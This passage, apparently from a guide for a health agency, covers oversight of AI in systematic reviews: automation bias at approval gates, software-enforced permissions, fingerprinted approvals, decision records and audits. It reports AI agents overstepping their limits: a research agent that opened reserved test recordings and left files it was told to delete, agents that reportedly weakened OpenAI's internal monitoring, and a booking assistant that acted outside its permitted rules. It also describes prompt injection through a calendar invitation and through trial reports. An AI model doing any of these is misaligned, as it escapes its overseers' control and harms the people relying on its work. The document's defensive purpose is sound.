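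More requests can also make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer may read each of the first five requests but, by the three-hundredth routine one, approve a harmful action without noticing. The study used a model and did not observe real reviewers, but its reasoning fits the decline that Anthropic reports.

### When people make the result worse

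If AI is better than people at a task, even an attentive reviewer may replace the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as at an approval gate. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for studies of generative AI. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations so that tests with different scales can be compared.

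| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The 2026 comparison with the better performer uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments had no AI-only condition. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

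The averages hide a large difference between tasks. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than AI, the combination beat them both by 0.46 standard deviations. When AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns:

| Task | People | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

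Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over AI's. If so, people who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews would have no sound basis for overruling AI.

For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), experts supplied 50 unpublished calculations from across theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and after correcting them, they found that the model had been right each time.

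An expert relying on a faulty solution at an approval gate would have rejected those correct answers. The researchers found the errors because they investigated each disagreement. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) makes this part of its method by having physicists check the question and the reference solution before they conclude that the model is wrong. The agency's specification already requires work to stop when AI and the human screener disagree about a record. Whoever settles the disagreement should reread the study without assuming that the human screener was right.

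There are still reasons to keep people at some gates. Chandra and colleagues argue that physicists still need experts to choose questions, because current agents seem to have poor taste in problems and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting one. They base this on their own experience and could not measure it. The choice of question is also where the agency's gate does the most good, since a poor question affects everything after it. Some gates also exist for reasons other than accuracy, such as the board's duty to answer for its value judgements.

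For tasks with a checkable answer, dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person approve all of it. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task tended to have better results. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division may not have caused the better results. The agency could test this approach by letting AI extract the background entries while people concentrate on outcomes and disagreements.

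A gate can also limit the damage from a mistaken reviewer. If the statistician can return a calculation with an objection but cannot change the number, a wrong objection delays the work but does not change the correct answer. The agency would still need to give the disputed calculation to a second person so that a mistaken reviewer cannot block it indefinitely.

### What might keep a gate working

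As one safeguard, the European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on them, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still have too little time to check the work, such as four seconds per entry.

One of the easier remedies is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of its requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those rejections may reflect preference more than careful checking, but people still appear to engage more with a plan than with many small requests. The agency could replace dozens of approvals during the search with one approval of the full search strategy, and require any departure from it to go back to the librarian.

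**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** is the best-known defence against automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that this and similar techniques reduce over-reliance in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric risk decisions in which three such techniques failed to reduce bias.

The main drawback is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the task as well as check it. That is too much for 7,400 entries but reasonable for the 500 numbers behind the main results, and for the value judgements that the advisory group already makes from a blank column. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that recording the first answer also shows how often people switch after seeing AI's recommendation. If a reviewer switches every time, their approval adds nothing. The agency could also count how often switching was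 right.

Explanations have a mixed record. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies (731 participants) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. A quoted sentence with a page number is that easy to check, but a fluent paragraph on why a study is relevant may not be.

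**Planting known errors** shows whether a gate is catching errors. Suppose the agency inserts 20 wrong numbers into its extraction forms, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 90 real errors. That 60% catch rate suggests the forms had about 150 real errors, of which about 60 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%, so between about 20 and 160 real errors could remain.

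The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Omissions are the most common mistake in extraction, so some entries should say "not reported" when the study does report the figure. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and correct them all before the synthesis. Staff should know that the agency plants errors, but not when.

Planting errors may not keep people alert for long. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task that had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

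Telling reviewers what they missed may have a longer-lasting effect. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. The share of hidden defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence barely changed. Soon after each session, the agency could show each reviewer the planted errors they had missed.

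The agency should also decide in advance how to respond to a low catch rate. If reviewers still miss most of the planted errors when they have more time and fewer entries, the agency could have a second person extract those numbers independently. Leaving the approval step unchanged would let the board wrongly believe that the numbers had been reliably checked.

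## Enforcing the limits in software

A research plan can contain a safeguard that the research code violates. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, describes assigning a program built from large language models to develop an app that could listen to a concert by the band Goose and name the song. Meiklejohn supplied the recordings and the rules, and the program planned experiments, wrote and ran the code, and chose what to investigate next without asking for approval. One rule was to keep training data separate from test data. The program's report showed the two sets as separate, but they overlapped.

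The program was learning to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. The data leaked in this way:

1. The program joined performances into pairs, such as A with B and A with C.
2. It divided the pairs at random, so A–B might go into the training set and A–C into the test set.
3. During the test it met A again. It could score well by recognising A, without learning what performances of the same song have in common.

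A check for duplicate pairs would have found nothing wrong, because no pair was in both sets. But if each performance appears in five pairs and a fifth of all pairs go into the test set, only about one in 600 of the performances in test pairs will be new to the program. The remedy is to divide the performances first and then form pairs within each group. This wastes the roughly one-third of possible pairs that would have one performance in each group. Correcting the split lowered the program's score, but the program had still learned something useful.

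The stricter written method for Meiklejohn's second attempt reserved 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its approach. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from opening them. Meiklejohn also told the program to delete every file from the first attempt. It cleared the project folder but left 1,120 files from the two abandoned attempts in shared storage. A later round of work loaded 131 of those files, which had little effect on its results.

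This is one person's account of one project, but it shows that a label can do little. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which the researchers assembled the final test data only after the agent had finished its search. An agent with internet access might still download such data, so the paper suggests disabling that access or restricting which files the agent can open.

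### Instructions and controls

A limit in a prompt or policy works only if the model follows it, whereas separate software can refuse a prohibited action even if the model attempts it. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that language models comply with instructions only probabilistically, and may break them because of planning errors or the side effects of a tool. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a system that raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models by checking agents' actions against formal rules.

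A model may also misread what its instructions allow. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Agents can cause smaller problems in the same way when they try to complete a task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, pointed to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes outside the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The gym's software evidently did not enforce its booking rule.

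The health agency's role specification is also only a written limit until someone builds it into the software. If the agent's account can delete records, the rule "AI must not remove a record" has no more force than the label on Meiklejohn's recordings.

### Accounts, access and tools

Software can apply different rules to AI and people only if it can tell them apart, so each agent needs its own account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and refusing any agent that is not on a trusted register. At the health agency, this would stop an agent from acting under the librarian's name, though it would not reveal that the librarian had pasted in a chatbot's answer.

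The account should also be linked to the person who gave the agent its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents. It found that an organisation could trace every action to the role the agent ran under, but not to the person the agent was working for.

**Read-only access** lets an agent open a source but not change or delete it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes three tiers of permission: reading only, also writing in named folders, and running commands. The agency could let its screening agent read the 5,000 records and write only in a folder for its proposals. The agent then couldn't delete a record or alter an abstract, but it could still misread one. Read-only access is also too permissive when reading itself does the harm,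 as with Meiklejohn's reserved recordings. Under the agency's specification, the screening agent must not see the human screener's choices, so its account should have no access to them.

**A list of permitted tools** prevents actions that the task never needs, such as emailing a study's authors. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents typically have access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

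A list of permitted tools cannot prevent their misuse, such as a database search with a poor query. A tool can also change without changing its name. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service, which should prompt a new decision about whether to allow the tool. The agency's list should therefore name versions as well as tools.

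*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose one of the agency's agents can read unpublished manuscripts and another can send queries to an outside database. If the first passes text to the second, a confidential finding could leave the agency in a search query, though neither agent has exceeded its permissions. Surapani and colleagues examined three typical set-ups, and none could limit what agents learned by combining information from many permitted actions.

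### Order, forms and approvals

Software can also enforce the order of the work. *ActPlane* can block a programming agent from saving a change to the project's history unless its tests have passed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method, which records past events and checks them before allowing each new action. At the agency, software could keep the analysis script locked until the statistician had approved the plan. This stops an agent from skipping a step, but it cannot ensure that anyone did the step well, since the script would unlock even if the statistician approved the plan without reading it.

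**An output form with no field for a verdict** can keep AI from officially recording a judgement. For the analysis step, the agency's form could have fields for a passage, its page number and the point it bears on, but none for rating the study. The software would reject an answer with an extra field. An agent could still write "this serious flaw makes the result unreliable" in a comment box, so the form should accept only exact quotations, which software can check against the source. Even then, the agent could choose the most damaging passages from one study and the most flattering from another.

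**Tying an approval to one exact version** prevents changes after the decision. When a person approves a file, the software calculates a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one letter gives a different code. Before the work continues, the software calculates the code again and stops if the two don't match.

Many agent systems lack a reliable check of this kind. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten programs for running agents. They could test the link between approval and action in eight of them. In four of those eight, the action that ran could differ from the one a person had approved.

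Even a matching fingerprint can give false assurance because, as the title of *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) suggests, an approved file may depend on other things that have changed. The agency's analysis script might match the approved version but read a list of eligible studies that an agent has since edited. The fingerprint should therefore cover the script, the data, the eligibility rules and the version of the statistics software.

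**Separate credentials for proposing and approving** stop an agent from approving its own work. A credential, such as a password or a digital key, proves an account's identity to the system. The screening agent's credential would let it submit a proposal, but accepting the proposal would require the lead reviewer's credential. If the agent wrote "approved by the lead reviewer" in a comment, the system would still not accept the proposal.

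This protection fails if the agent can obtain the reviewer's credential, for example because it runs on a computer where the reviewer is logged in. One of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey keeps credentials in a separate program, which carries out an action only if it matches what the user approved. Even with separate credentials, the reviewer may not read the proposals, and an agent may send too many. Pollishetty and Cargill could test seven programs for a limit on floods of approval requests within a run, and none had one.

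### One request, from attempt to log entry

Suppose the screening agent reaches record 3118, the abstract of a trial that used an older name for the disease. The agent does not recognise the name and tries to exclude the record.

| Step | What the agent or person does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the record | Allows it, because the agent's account can read records |
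| 2 | The agent asks the database to exclude the record | Refuses, leaves the record in place and tells the agent to submit a proposal |
| 3 | The agent proposes "exclude, wrong disease" and quotes the abstract | Checks the quotation, stores a fingerprint of the record and the eligibility rules, and sends the proposal to the lead reviewer |
| 4 | The lead reviewer reads the abstract, recognises the older name and rejects the proposal | Checks that the account belongs to the lead reviewer, and marks the record "keep" |
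| 5 | Nobody needs to do anything | Completes a log entry that the agent cannot edit |

The log for record 3118 might show that the screening agent tried to exclude the record at 10:42 and the software blocked it. At 10:43, the agent proposed exclusion on the grounds that the record covered the wrong disease. At 11:15, the lead reviewer rejected the proposal because the record used an older name for the disease. The log would also show that version 4 of the eligibility rules applied.

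The database needs only a short rule to do this:

```
exclude(record, account, proposal):
    if account does not belong to the lead reviewer:
        log "blocked"
        keep the record and stop
    if fingerprint(record, rules) differs from proposal.fingerprint:
        log "proposal out of date"
        keep the record and stop
    move the record to the excluded list
    log "excluded"
```

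The agent's request in step 2 fails the first test. If the lead reviewer had agreed with the proposal, the second test would have checked that neither the record nor the eligibility rules had changed since the proposal. If either test fails, the record stays in the review, which is the safer outcome. If a record is excluded, it moves to a list that reviewers can still search.

The agency also has to choose where to put the rule. Surapani and colleagues explain that a check close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent may reach the tool by another route. A check close to the data is harder to avoid but has less information about why the request was made. The rule on exclusions belongs in the database because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons and should apply to every route. The agency could add a check near the agent for rules that depend on earlier steps, such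 as whether the agent has already accessed restricted material.

The rule must also keep its limits when it is converted into the permissions that the database offers. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service will correctly accept the agent's credential and let the agent write to anyone. Similarly, a database with a single "edit" permission that covers both labelling and removing records could not enforce the agency's specification. The agency would have to put another program between the agent and the database and give the database credential only to that program.

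Enforcement also cannot correct a badly written rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) stresses that the guarantees depend on the policy being correct, and that reliably turning ordinary language into formal rules is still an open problem. A rule that no pair may appear in both sets would have enforced the wrong version of Meiklejohn's safeguard. The rule had to apply to performances, and seeing that required knowledge of the project. The agency's rule on exclusions is easier to write because it names one action and one person who may take it.

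### Why permissions do not control influence

Permissions can block a harmful action without anyone having to detect bad intentions. Surapani and colleagues describe a user asking a calendar assistant to summarise a week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. This is prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads acts as an instruction. The system doesn't have to recognise the attack to block the agent's attempts to look up the salary and send the email, because the task gave the agent permission only to read the calendar.

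But the assistant is still allowed to write the summary, and text in the same invitation might lead it to describe an optional meeting as urgent. At the health agency, a trial report could contain hidden instructions for AI to describe the results favourably. An agent that can only read the report and fill in a form could follow those instructions without attempting a forbidden action.

A summary can also be slanted without any attack. An agent may open only permitted files and complete every field correctly, yet produce ten accurate quotations about deaths prevented and one about overdiagnosis. The database would accept this output because the agent broke no rules.

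Restricting the form of an answer does not necessarily reduce its influence. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a source can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a confidential draft may leave the organisation. The answer contains very little information but settles the matter if the system acts on it. ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants were almost as short and had a similar effect.

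Zhou and Zhang recommend recording what each source is allowed to determine. For instance, a directory may supply Alice's address, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob cannot add him to the permitted recipients. The agency could likewise treat an agent's output as evidence that a person may consider, never as approval for the next step. This would prevent automatic decisions, but it would not stop a board from habitually following whatever it reads.

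Software can still make some kinds of slant harder to introduce. It could require an entry for every outcome in the protocol, show the outcomes in a fixed order, and reject "none found" unless the log contains a search for that outcome. These checks would catch a missing section on overdiagnosis, but not a weak one. To catch a weak one, the agency still needs people to judge the evidence themselves before they see AI's account of it.

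### Costs and workarounds

Controls also block legitimate work. If they wrongly refused one request per hundred of the 7,400 extraction entries, and each refusal took a person ten minutes to resolve, the agency would lose about 12 hours. Fingerprints add another delay, because correcting a spelling mistake in the eligibility rules would make every waiting proposal out of date. The head of the review could be allowed to carry proposals over after a trivial correction, but a correction that looks trivial may change the meaning of a rule.

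Giving an agent exactly the permissions it needs is difficult. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that a system's estimate of those permissions can be too narrow or too broad. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the agent explore within limits, then choosing a plan that fits its existing permissions, and asking for more only if no adequate plan fits. They also suggest reusing an approval for later actions within its scope. The agency has an easier task than a laboratory with an open-ended research agent, because a systematic review follows known steps and most of the permissions it needs are predictable.

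Standards are still developing. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most frequent requests in responses to NIST, the US standards agency. These include separate agent identities, limited credentials, and an enforcement layer that applies fixed rules. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has published a summary of the comments but is still asking for more, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

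The Model Context Protocol is an existing standard for connecting agents to tools. Its July 2026 revision lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when an action requires them. But Surapani and colleagues point out that the protocol governs only the connection between an agent's program and a tool server. It does not ensure that permissions narrow when one agent passes work to another.

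People tend to avoid inconvenient controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a fictional company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the agent's account is genuine. Most Claude Code users similarly turned off some or all of its permission requests. Staff at the health agency might share a reviewer's password, or paste abstracts into a public chatbot that the agency's controls do not cover.

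The agency can reduce the temptation to share passwords when a deadline is close by making exceptions quick to obtain. A named person could grant extra access for one task, with an expiry time. Someone should also review the refusals each week. If most of them blocked legitimate work, the rule needs changing. If there are no refusals, the agents may be staying within their limits or the check may not be running, so the agency should regularly test the check by using a test agent's account to try to exclude a record.

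## Records and audits of what AI did

The health agency's database logs every exclusion that an agent attempts, but readers of the report never see that log, and it doesn't cover meetings or private chat windows. Anyone who later wants to know how much AI shaped the report has to rely on whatever else the team wrote down.

### Disclosure, decision records and audit trails

| | What it contains | At the agency | What a reader can learn |
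|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A statement that the team used AI, usually with the tool's name and purpose | A sentence or two in the report | Whether to ask more |
| Decision record | A short log, kept during the work, of which choices AI shaped and who made them | About a dozen entries | Which options AI added, ranked or removed |
| Audit trail | The stored inputs, outputs, actions and approvals | Tens of thousands of log entries | What happened at each step, and in what order |

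Journals mostly ask researchers to disclose that they used AI. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, PLOS Biology, 3 December 2026) argues that this doesn't show which choices AI shaped, at a time when AI systems are helping researchers decide what to study. It proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, so that other people can check those choices. Anna Pertl, the doctoral student who used Google's Co-Scientist, could have truthfully disclosed that an AI system generated her hypotheses, but readers would not have learned that she first had to correct its version of the question, or that it discarded all but one of its strategies.

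Records of what AI did in research are rare. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking*, from a group of open-source offices at the University of California, describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or whether the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised them.

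Disclosure is also patchy. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (October 2026) examined health technology assessments, which advise health systems on what to pay for, and found that 3 of 1,391 documents disclosed an AI component. The article notes that this count can't show how many of the other 1,388 involved AI without disclosing it. It also argues that disclosure rules grew out of concern about who wrote a document, but that in this field what selected the evidence matters more.

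Few people want a detailed record of everything AI did. The International Science Council (2026), in its principles for a global reporting standard, separates minor assistance from contributions that replace a researcher's decision-making. *Beyond integration*, an October 2026 article on mixed methods research, recommends more detail where AI had more influence on the findings, regardless of how many prompts the researchers typed. Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, applies the same idea through two sets of fields. For language polishing, researchers record the tool, its purpose, the stage of work, how a person checked the output, and that they entered no sensitive material. When AI helps with synthesis, analysis or interpretation, they also record the version, dates, prompts, inputs, privacy safeguards, and what happened to each output. Nobody has yet tested whether Cwik's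 framework improves research.

### Filling in a decision record

The agency needs a rule for which choices need an entry. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), a paper on recording experiments that AI helps to run, suggests recording consequential choices, such as why researchers stopped an experiment, without asking people to describe every adjustment. In one instrument session, 671 logged events reduced to 215 rounds of observing, adjusting and observing again, all under one unchanged policy. The agency's 5,000 screening decisions similarly apply one set of eligibility rules, so the choice of rules and any later exception each need an entry. The rest can stay in the automatic log.

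For AI-controlled experiments, the same paper lists fields that include the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, the chosen action, any human override and the outcome. The agency could combine these with Cwik's fields. Here is an entry from the first step of its review, when the team was settling the question:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice and date | What to compare the screening programme with; 3 March |
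| Goal | Show the board every option it could realistically fund |
| AI's task | List comparisons missing from the draft question |
| Tool and inputs | Model, version and prompt number; the draft question and four earlier reviews; no personal data |
| Options | No screening (from the head of the review); targeted screening, or a longer gap between tests (from AI) |
| AI's advice | Ranked targeted screening last because "few trials" had studied it |
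| Check | The librarian ran a quick search and found six trials |
| Decision | Compare the programme with no screening and with targeted screening |
| Who decided, and why | Head of the review; the agency could afford a targeted programme, and a longer gap can wait for a later review |
| Effect on later steps | The search needs terms for people at higher risk |
| Outcome (added in September) | Five of the 50 included studies tested targeted screening |

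An entry like this takes perhaps ten minutes to write. The most useful fields are probably the options and AI's advice, because they show what the team turned down. If the head of the review had followed the ranking, a board member could still have found targeted screening in the record and asked why it was dropped.

Someone has to write the entry during the work. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an investor's essay, warns that scientists who reconstruct their reasoning afterwards will produce "another polished account". They may not be able to reconstruct it at all. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how people make sense of long agent runs, interviewed 12 researchers, all of whom struggled to work out what an agent had chosen and why. One had watched an agent discard promising hypotheses without any visible reasoning. Even a record kept during the work may not be candid, because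 people may write with its future readers in mind.

Some judgements are better recorded in a running list than in a single entry. In Springer Nature Research Communities' *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, a researcher describes a paper that seemed to independently confirm an earlier cancer finding but had reused an earlier public dataset. Counting both papers would have overstated the support for the finding. The researcher now keeps a ledger that links papers, patient groups and datasets, with a source for every judgement about whether two studies are independent. AI can match names and sample descriptions for such a ledger, but the crucial detail may be one sentence in a supplement.

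### The PRISMA-trAIce checklist

PRISMA is the standard guideline on what a systematic review should report. It includes a flow diagram that shows the number of records at each stage. In *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025) proposed an extension called PRISMA-trAIce for reviews that use AI as a tool. The text mentions 14 items, but the published table has 17. The items cover the tool and its version, the task, the inputs and outputs, the full prompts, any performance tests, how the team stored its data, and the limitations.

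Two items directly concern AI's role. Item M8 covers how many reviewers checked AI's output, whether they worked independently, how they saw the output, what proportion they checked and how they settled disagreements. Item R1 is a flow diagram that separates the records AI excluded from those people excluded. The agency would need a third category for records that AI proposed to exclude and a person then excluded. Otherwise, if a reviewer accepted 4,950 proposals without reading them, the diagram would show 4,950 human decisions.

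The checklist describes a review's general procedure. A team could complete every item without recording any individual choices, and readers would have to trust the team's statement of the proportion it checked.

Holst and colleagues adapted their items from existing guidelines on AI research. They held no formal consensus process and did not test the checklist with users, arguing that a process lasting years might produce an outdated guideline. The group that oversees PRISMA declined to endorse the checklist in an August letter, *PRISMA-trAIce* (Moher, Page and colleagues, 2026), because the checklist's developers had not followed the group's procedures and had explained little about how they chose the items. The group agrees that PRISMA needs guidance on AI tools and promises an official version soon. Until then, the agency can use the 17 items as a reminder of what to report, but it should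 not present them as a PRISMA standard.

### The AI Research Object

A fuller proposal, *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, April 2026), suggests that researchers package their use of AI as an "AI Research Object", the way they already package datasets and code. The object contains at least the model and version, the settings, the prompts and responses, the generated output, and a record of human edits that separates AI's text from the author's decisions.

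A one-page inspection card at the top of the package lists the settings, the intended use, the human oversight, the limitations and the files available for inspection. In the demonstration, a small language model, LLaMA 3.1, turned people's reading notes into a draft survey of earlier research. The prompt limited citations to the papers in the notes and required the model to mark any claim the notes did not support.

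To protect confidential material, Binkyte and colleagues replaced the transcripts in their package with file fingerprints. They also suggest giving different readers different levels of access. A journal's reviewer might see the settings and fingerprints, while a trusted auditor sees redacted logs. A fingerprint can confirm that a text is unchanged only if somebody has kept the original, so the agency would still have to store the full version securely.

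Some parts of the package are still only the team's own statements. The sample card includes a statement that the authors verified every claim and reference, which is no easier to check than an ordinary disclosure. The edit trace is better evidence where a person changed something, but it doesn't show whether anyone carefully read the paragraphs left unchanged. Binkyte and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could alter a log afterwards. The agency could guard against this by sending a fingerprint of each day's log to an office outside the review team.

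This is the proposal's only demonstration, and it covers one stage of research. Its developers recognise that a complete package is hard to assemble because people often split their work across several AI services, and that nobody has tested whether reviewers would find the package useful.

### Comparing the specification with the logs

An audit of AI's role checks whether people and software did what the role specification required. This is separate from checking whether a result is correct, since a team can break its own rules and still get the right answer.

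The auditor first turns each row of the specification into a question about the logs. Did any account other than the lead reviewer's accept an exclusion? Did the screening agent open the human screener's choices? Do all 5,000 records have a decision from both? Software can check every entry, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. Suppose the logs show a new model version on 14 April but no test on the sentinel studies until 22 April. Every record that AI screened in those eight days was screened in breach of the retesting rule, even if its decisions were good.

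The auditor then does the same with the decision record and finds a small breach in the entry for 3 March. AI ranked the comparisons at the question step, but the specification only mentions suggesting them. Nobody was harmed, because the librarian checked. The agency should still either permit rankings or change the prompt, since the next head of review may not ask for a check.

### Sampling cases

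Some breaches need a person to recognise them, such as a quoted sentence that has nothing to do with the reason AI gave. The auditor can look for these in a random sample. If a sample of 300 from the 5,000 screened records shows no breach, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean records would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%.

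Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* clean cases, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. Sixty clean cases give a limit of 5%, and it takes about 3,000 from a large pool to reach 0.1%. The limit rises if the auditor finds breaches:

| Breaches in 300 cases | True rate probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A 1% limit on breaches may be too high. It allows nearly 50 breaches among the 5,000 records, about as many as there are relevant studies. That many would be tolerable if each breach were just a badly chosen quotation, but not if a breach could make the review miss a trial.

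The calculation depends on a random sample. If the lead reviewer picks the 300 records, or the auditor takes the first 300, they may all come from weeks when everybody was being careful. The sample can also be smaller than it looks if the records are grouped. An extraction form has about 148 entries, so two complete forms supply nearly 300. But if the breach is a reviewer approving whole forms unread, the auditor has examined only two cases. If there are 50 forms and the two examined are clean, that result is compatible with as many as 38 of the 50 having been approved unread.

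An audit can only find breaches that leave a trace in the records. If only half of them do, a clean sample of 300 records puts the upper limit on the breach rate at 2% instead of 1%, and if one in ten does, the limit rises to 10%. If a reviewer pasted abstracts into a public chatbot and typed its answers into the agency's system, the records would look exactly like those of a reviewer who followed the rules, and a larger sample would not reveal the breach.

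### Re-running steps and interviewing approvers

Re-running a step tests whether the log is complete. The statistician's script should give exactly the same numbers from the same data. A language model may give different outputs even with the same settings, so Binkyte and colleagues aim only for approximate reproduction. The auditor therefore has to know how much variation is normal. In the screening study on social gaze, two identical runs of GPT-5.4 differed on about 8% of records. If the auditor re-ran 100 of the agency's records with the same model, eight differences would be normal, but thirty would suggest that the team had used a different prompt or file size from the one in the log. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor has only the stored outputs.

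Interviews can reveal what the logs don't record. The auditor might choose five of each person's approvals, ask what that person looked at, and only then show them the log entry. The auditor could also ask which other AI tools people used and when the official one was too slow. Staff are more likely to admit to a shortcut if the agency has promised not to punish ordinary ones. Memory fades quickly, so interviews should take place within days of the approvals.

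### How often and how fast people overrule AI

The overrule rate is easy to calculate but can be misleading. Suppose the reviewer who checks extraction changes 2% of AI's entries. The reviewer may have caught every error if AI got 2% wrong, but caught at most a quarter of them if it got 8% wrong. The rate can also be low because refusing takes longer than approving, or because people correct the work later, outside the system.

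One researcher in *Atlas* reported following an agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent set out the options with reasons. That figure is consistent with clear reasons helping the researcher recognise good advice, but also with their making mediocre advice more persuasive. A high overrule rate is just as ambiguous, since the tool may be poor or the reviewer may distrust a good one.

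To separate these explanations, the auditor needs to know how often AI was wrong. A second person could re-extract 200 of the accepted entries without seeing AI's answers. If 12 were wrong, about 6% of accepted entries would contain errors. With the 2% of entries that the reviewer changed, AI's error rate would be about 8%, so the reviewer would have caught only one error in four. The errors that the agency plants at its approval gates provide a second estimate of the share that reviewers catch.

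Review speed is useful supporting evidence. In the gaze study, the lead reviewer needed about a minute per record, so 400 approvals at three seconds each on the last afternoon before a deadline would be hard to defend. Averages hide such bursts, so the auditor should look at the spread of times. Logged times can also mislead, since a careful reviewer may read on paper and enter the decisions quickly afterwards, or a record may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch.

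When an audit finds a fault, correcting the one record may not be enough. *TRACE* (Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite, 2026) adapts five principles from studies of software teams for AI-assisted research. One is to treat an error as unresolved until someone has checked that the correction worked throughout the project, including in the instruction that caused the error. If a vague eligibility rule led AI to misjudge one trial, the agency has to rewrite the rule and find every other record it affected.

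### How ICML caught reviewers who broke its rules

In 2026 ICML, a leading machine learning conference, showed that an organisation can make a hidden breach of its rules leave evidence. Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should use language models, partly because some authors do not want their papers fed to one. After two surveys, the organisers set two policies. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

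Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' own account, describe how they tested compliance:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
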